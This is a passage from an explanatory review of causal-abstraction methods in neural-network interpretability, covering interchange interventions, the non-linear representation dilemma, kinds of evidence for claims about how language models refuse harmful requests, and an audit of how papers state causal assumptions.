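BERT's perfect score had another explanation. Geiger, Wu and their colleagues searched within the directions that seemed to encode the relation between the two words, and found that they could swap the identity of one word separately, with an IIA of 97 to 98 percent. The directions therefore encoded the two words separately, and the network had not yet computed the relation between them. The same search in the equality network reached an IIA of only about 50 percent, which suggests that this network had replaced the identities of the two objects with whether they matched.

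The adding network shows how such a mistake can go undetected in every test. Suppose one layer holds x, y and z in separate neurons and the next layer adds all three at once. Swapping the neurons for x and y together always gives x′ + y′ + z, where a prime marks a number from the source. This matches the prediction of a model that adds x and y first. Swapping the neurons for y and z together always gives x + y′ + z′, which matches the prediction of a model that adds y and z first. Both models score 100 percent, although they add the numbers in different orders and the network follows neither. Swapping the neurons for x alone would reveal the problem, because it would show that x can change while y stays the same, so the neurons for x and y hold more than the sum of the two.

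Maxime Méloux and three co-authors found in 2025 that this difficulty is general and that many algorithms can match the same network. A high IIA can rule out only those rival algorithms that have been tried and scored badly on the same tests.

### Flexible mappings can fit almost any algorithm

DAS looks only for straight directions, which makes it a linear method. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping between network and algorithm can take any form, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five assumptions:

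- The possible inputs can be listed, as all strings of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Because each activation identifies its input, a flexible enough mapping can recover the input and calculate any variable the algorithm uses. After a swap, it can produce an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts. The mapping then carries out the algorithm itself, so the match is not evidence that the network follows it.

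Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such mappings in practice. They used the names task and Pythia, a family of language models. The proposed algorithm has one variable, for which of the two names the sentence repeats. A flexible mapping reached an IIA of 100 percent in untrained Pythia models with random weights. In the largest model tested, IIA was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000.

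In the equality task, flexible mappings scored almost perfectly even in the third layer, where linear ones had failed. They also scored above 80 percent in untrained networks. But they stayed near 50 percent for a proposed model in which the network begins by copying the first object. Sutter and colleagues suspect the mapping was too small. Their theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but training may not find it.

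One remedy is to test a mapping on new material. The flexible mapping's IIA was low when the test sentences contained names absent from training. A mapping that had found a variable the network uses should have worked for new names too.

Another remedy is to allow only linear mappings. In the largest Pythia model, the linear IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would hope. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear mappings. The linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have learned some of the task. If a network uses curved representations, a linear search will miss them.

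Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network. Geiger, Wu and their colleagues did this with DAS and found that IIA was no better than chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because a larger random network contains more structure that the search can exploit. Linear methods such as DAS therefore need this check too.

The competition's non-linear entries raise the same concern. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods might find variables that the network does not contain, and ask for more controls. The more flexible entry uses its extra layers only during training, which may limit this risk. The simpler entry did about as well on the city variables.

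*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) raises a different problem, which affects even a single straight direction. The size of a learned direction's effect depends on what the search rewards. Suppose that replacing an activation raises two of its coordinates by 1 each. The first change raises the output by 3 and the second lowers it by 2, so replacing the whole activation raises the output by 1. A search that rewards large effects would choose a direction close to the first coordinate, with an effect of about 3. The paper therefore compares the effect of every learned direction with that of replacing the whole activation.

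### What three kinds of evidence show about refusal

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the three levels of causal question to claims about why a language model refuses harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

| Evidence | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
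| Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the edit will work against new jailbreaks |
| Changing the activations in one jailbroken run produces a refusal | This change would have caused a refusal in that run | The same change will work for other prompts |

Decoding is weak evidence because it can be confounded. An earlier layer might detect a hostile tone, and that detection could affect both the activations the classifier reads and, by another route, the refusal. The classifier would then predict refusals accurately even if editing those activations had no effect on them.

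An intervention rules out this explanation but leaves others open. If disabling a circuit stops a model from refusing, the circuit matters on the tested prompts, but disabling a different circuit might have the same effect. The available inputs also limit which explanations a test can distinguish. If every angry message in a data set is about money, no experiment on those messages can show whether a direction represents anger or money.

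Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for the claim in the last row, since an engineer can change the activation and run the same prompt again. Interpreting the change is harder, because the second run can show that a certain activation would have caused a refusal, but not that the activation represents the harmfulness of the request.

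*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends four tests for a claim that a set of components produces a behaviour. Researchers disable the set and see whether the behaviour weakens, replace everything else and see whether the behaviour persists, swap the set's activations between inputs and see whether the output changes to match, and check that other behaviours stay the same. They should compare the results of the first two tests with results for random sets of the same size. The last test would catch, for example, an edit that makes a model refuse harmful requests by making it refuse everything.

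### An audit of causal claims

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Activation patching, for instance, requires that the replacement does not switch on a normally inactive pathway. DAS requires that the search finds a real correspondence and not an accident of training. A high score does not show that either assumption holds.

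Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four did not state them. None tested whether its causal claim could be false, although three checked how sensitive their results were. Five treated a performance score as support for a causal claim, three did so in part, and two kept the two separate. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person did all the coding, so the figures do not show how common these practices are.

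Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers independently. Again, neither coder recorded a section on assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year, so they could not tell whether the full papers contained such a section. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers relied on a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

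The coders often disagreed. They agreed 57 percent of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.43 on the use of scores. Lin and Liu say the disagreement supports their argument, because coders would have easily recognised clearly stated assumptions. It could also mean that the coding rules were vague or that abstracts contain too little to judge.

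Lin and Liu want any paper that makes a causal claim to say so in its abstract. They also want it to name the strategy that supports the claim, list its assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They say researchers who consider interpretability to be engineering, and so exempt from such rules, can avoid the requirement by not using causal language. They accept that authors might respond with stock phrases, and ask reviewers to look for assumptions that an experiment could contradict. Sutter and colleagues come close to this standard. They number their five assumptions, discuss how plausible each one is, and acknowledge that the assumption that every output can be reached from every layer may fail in theory.
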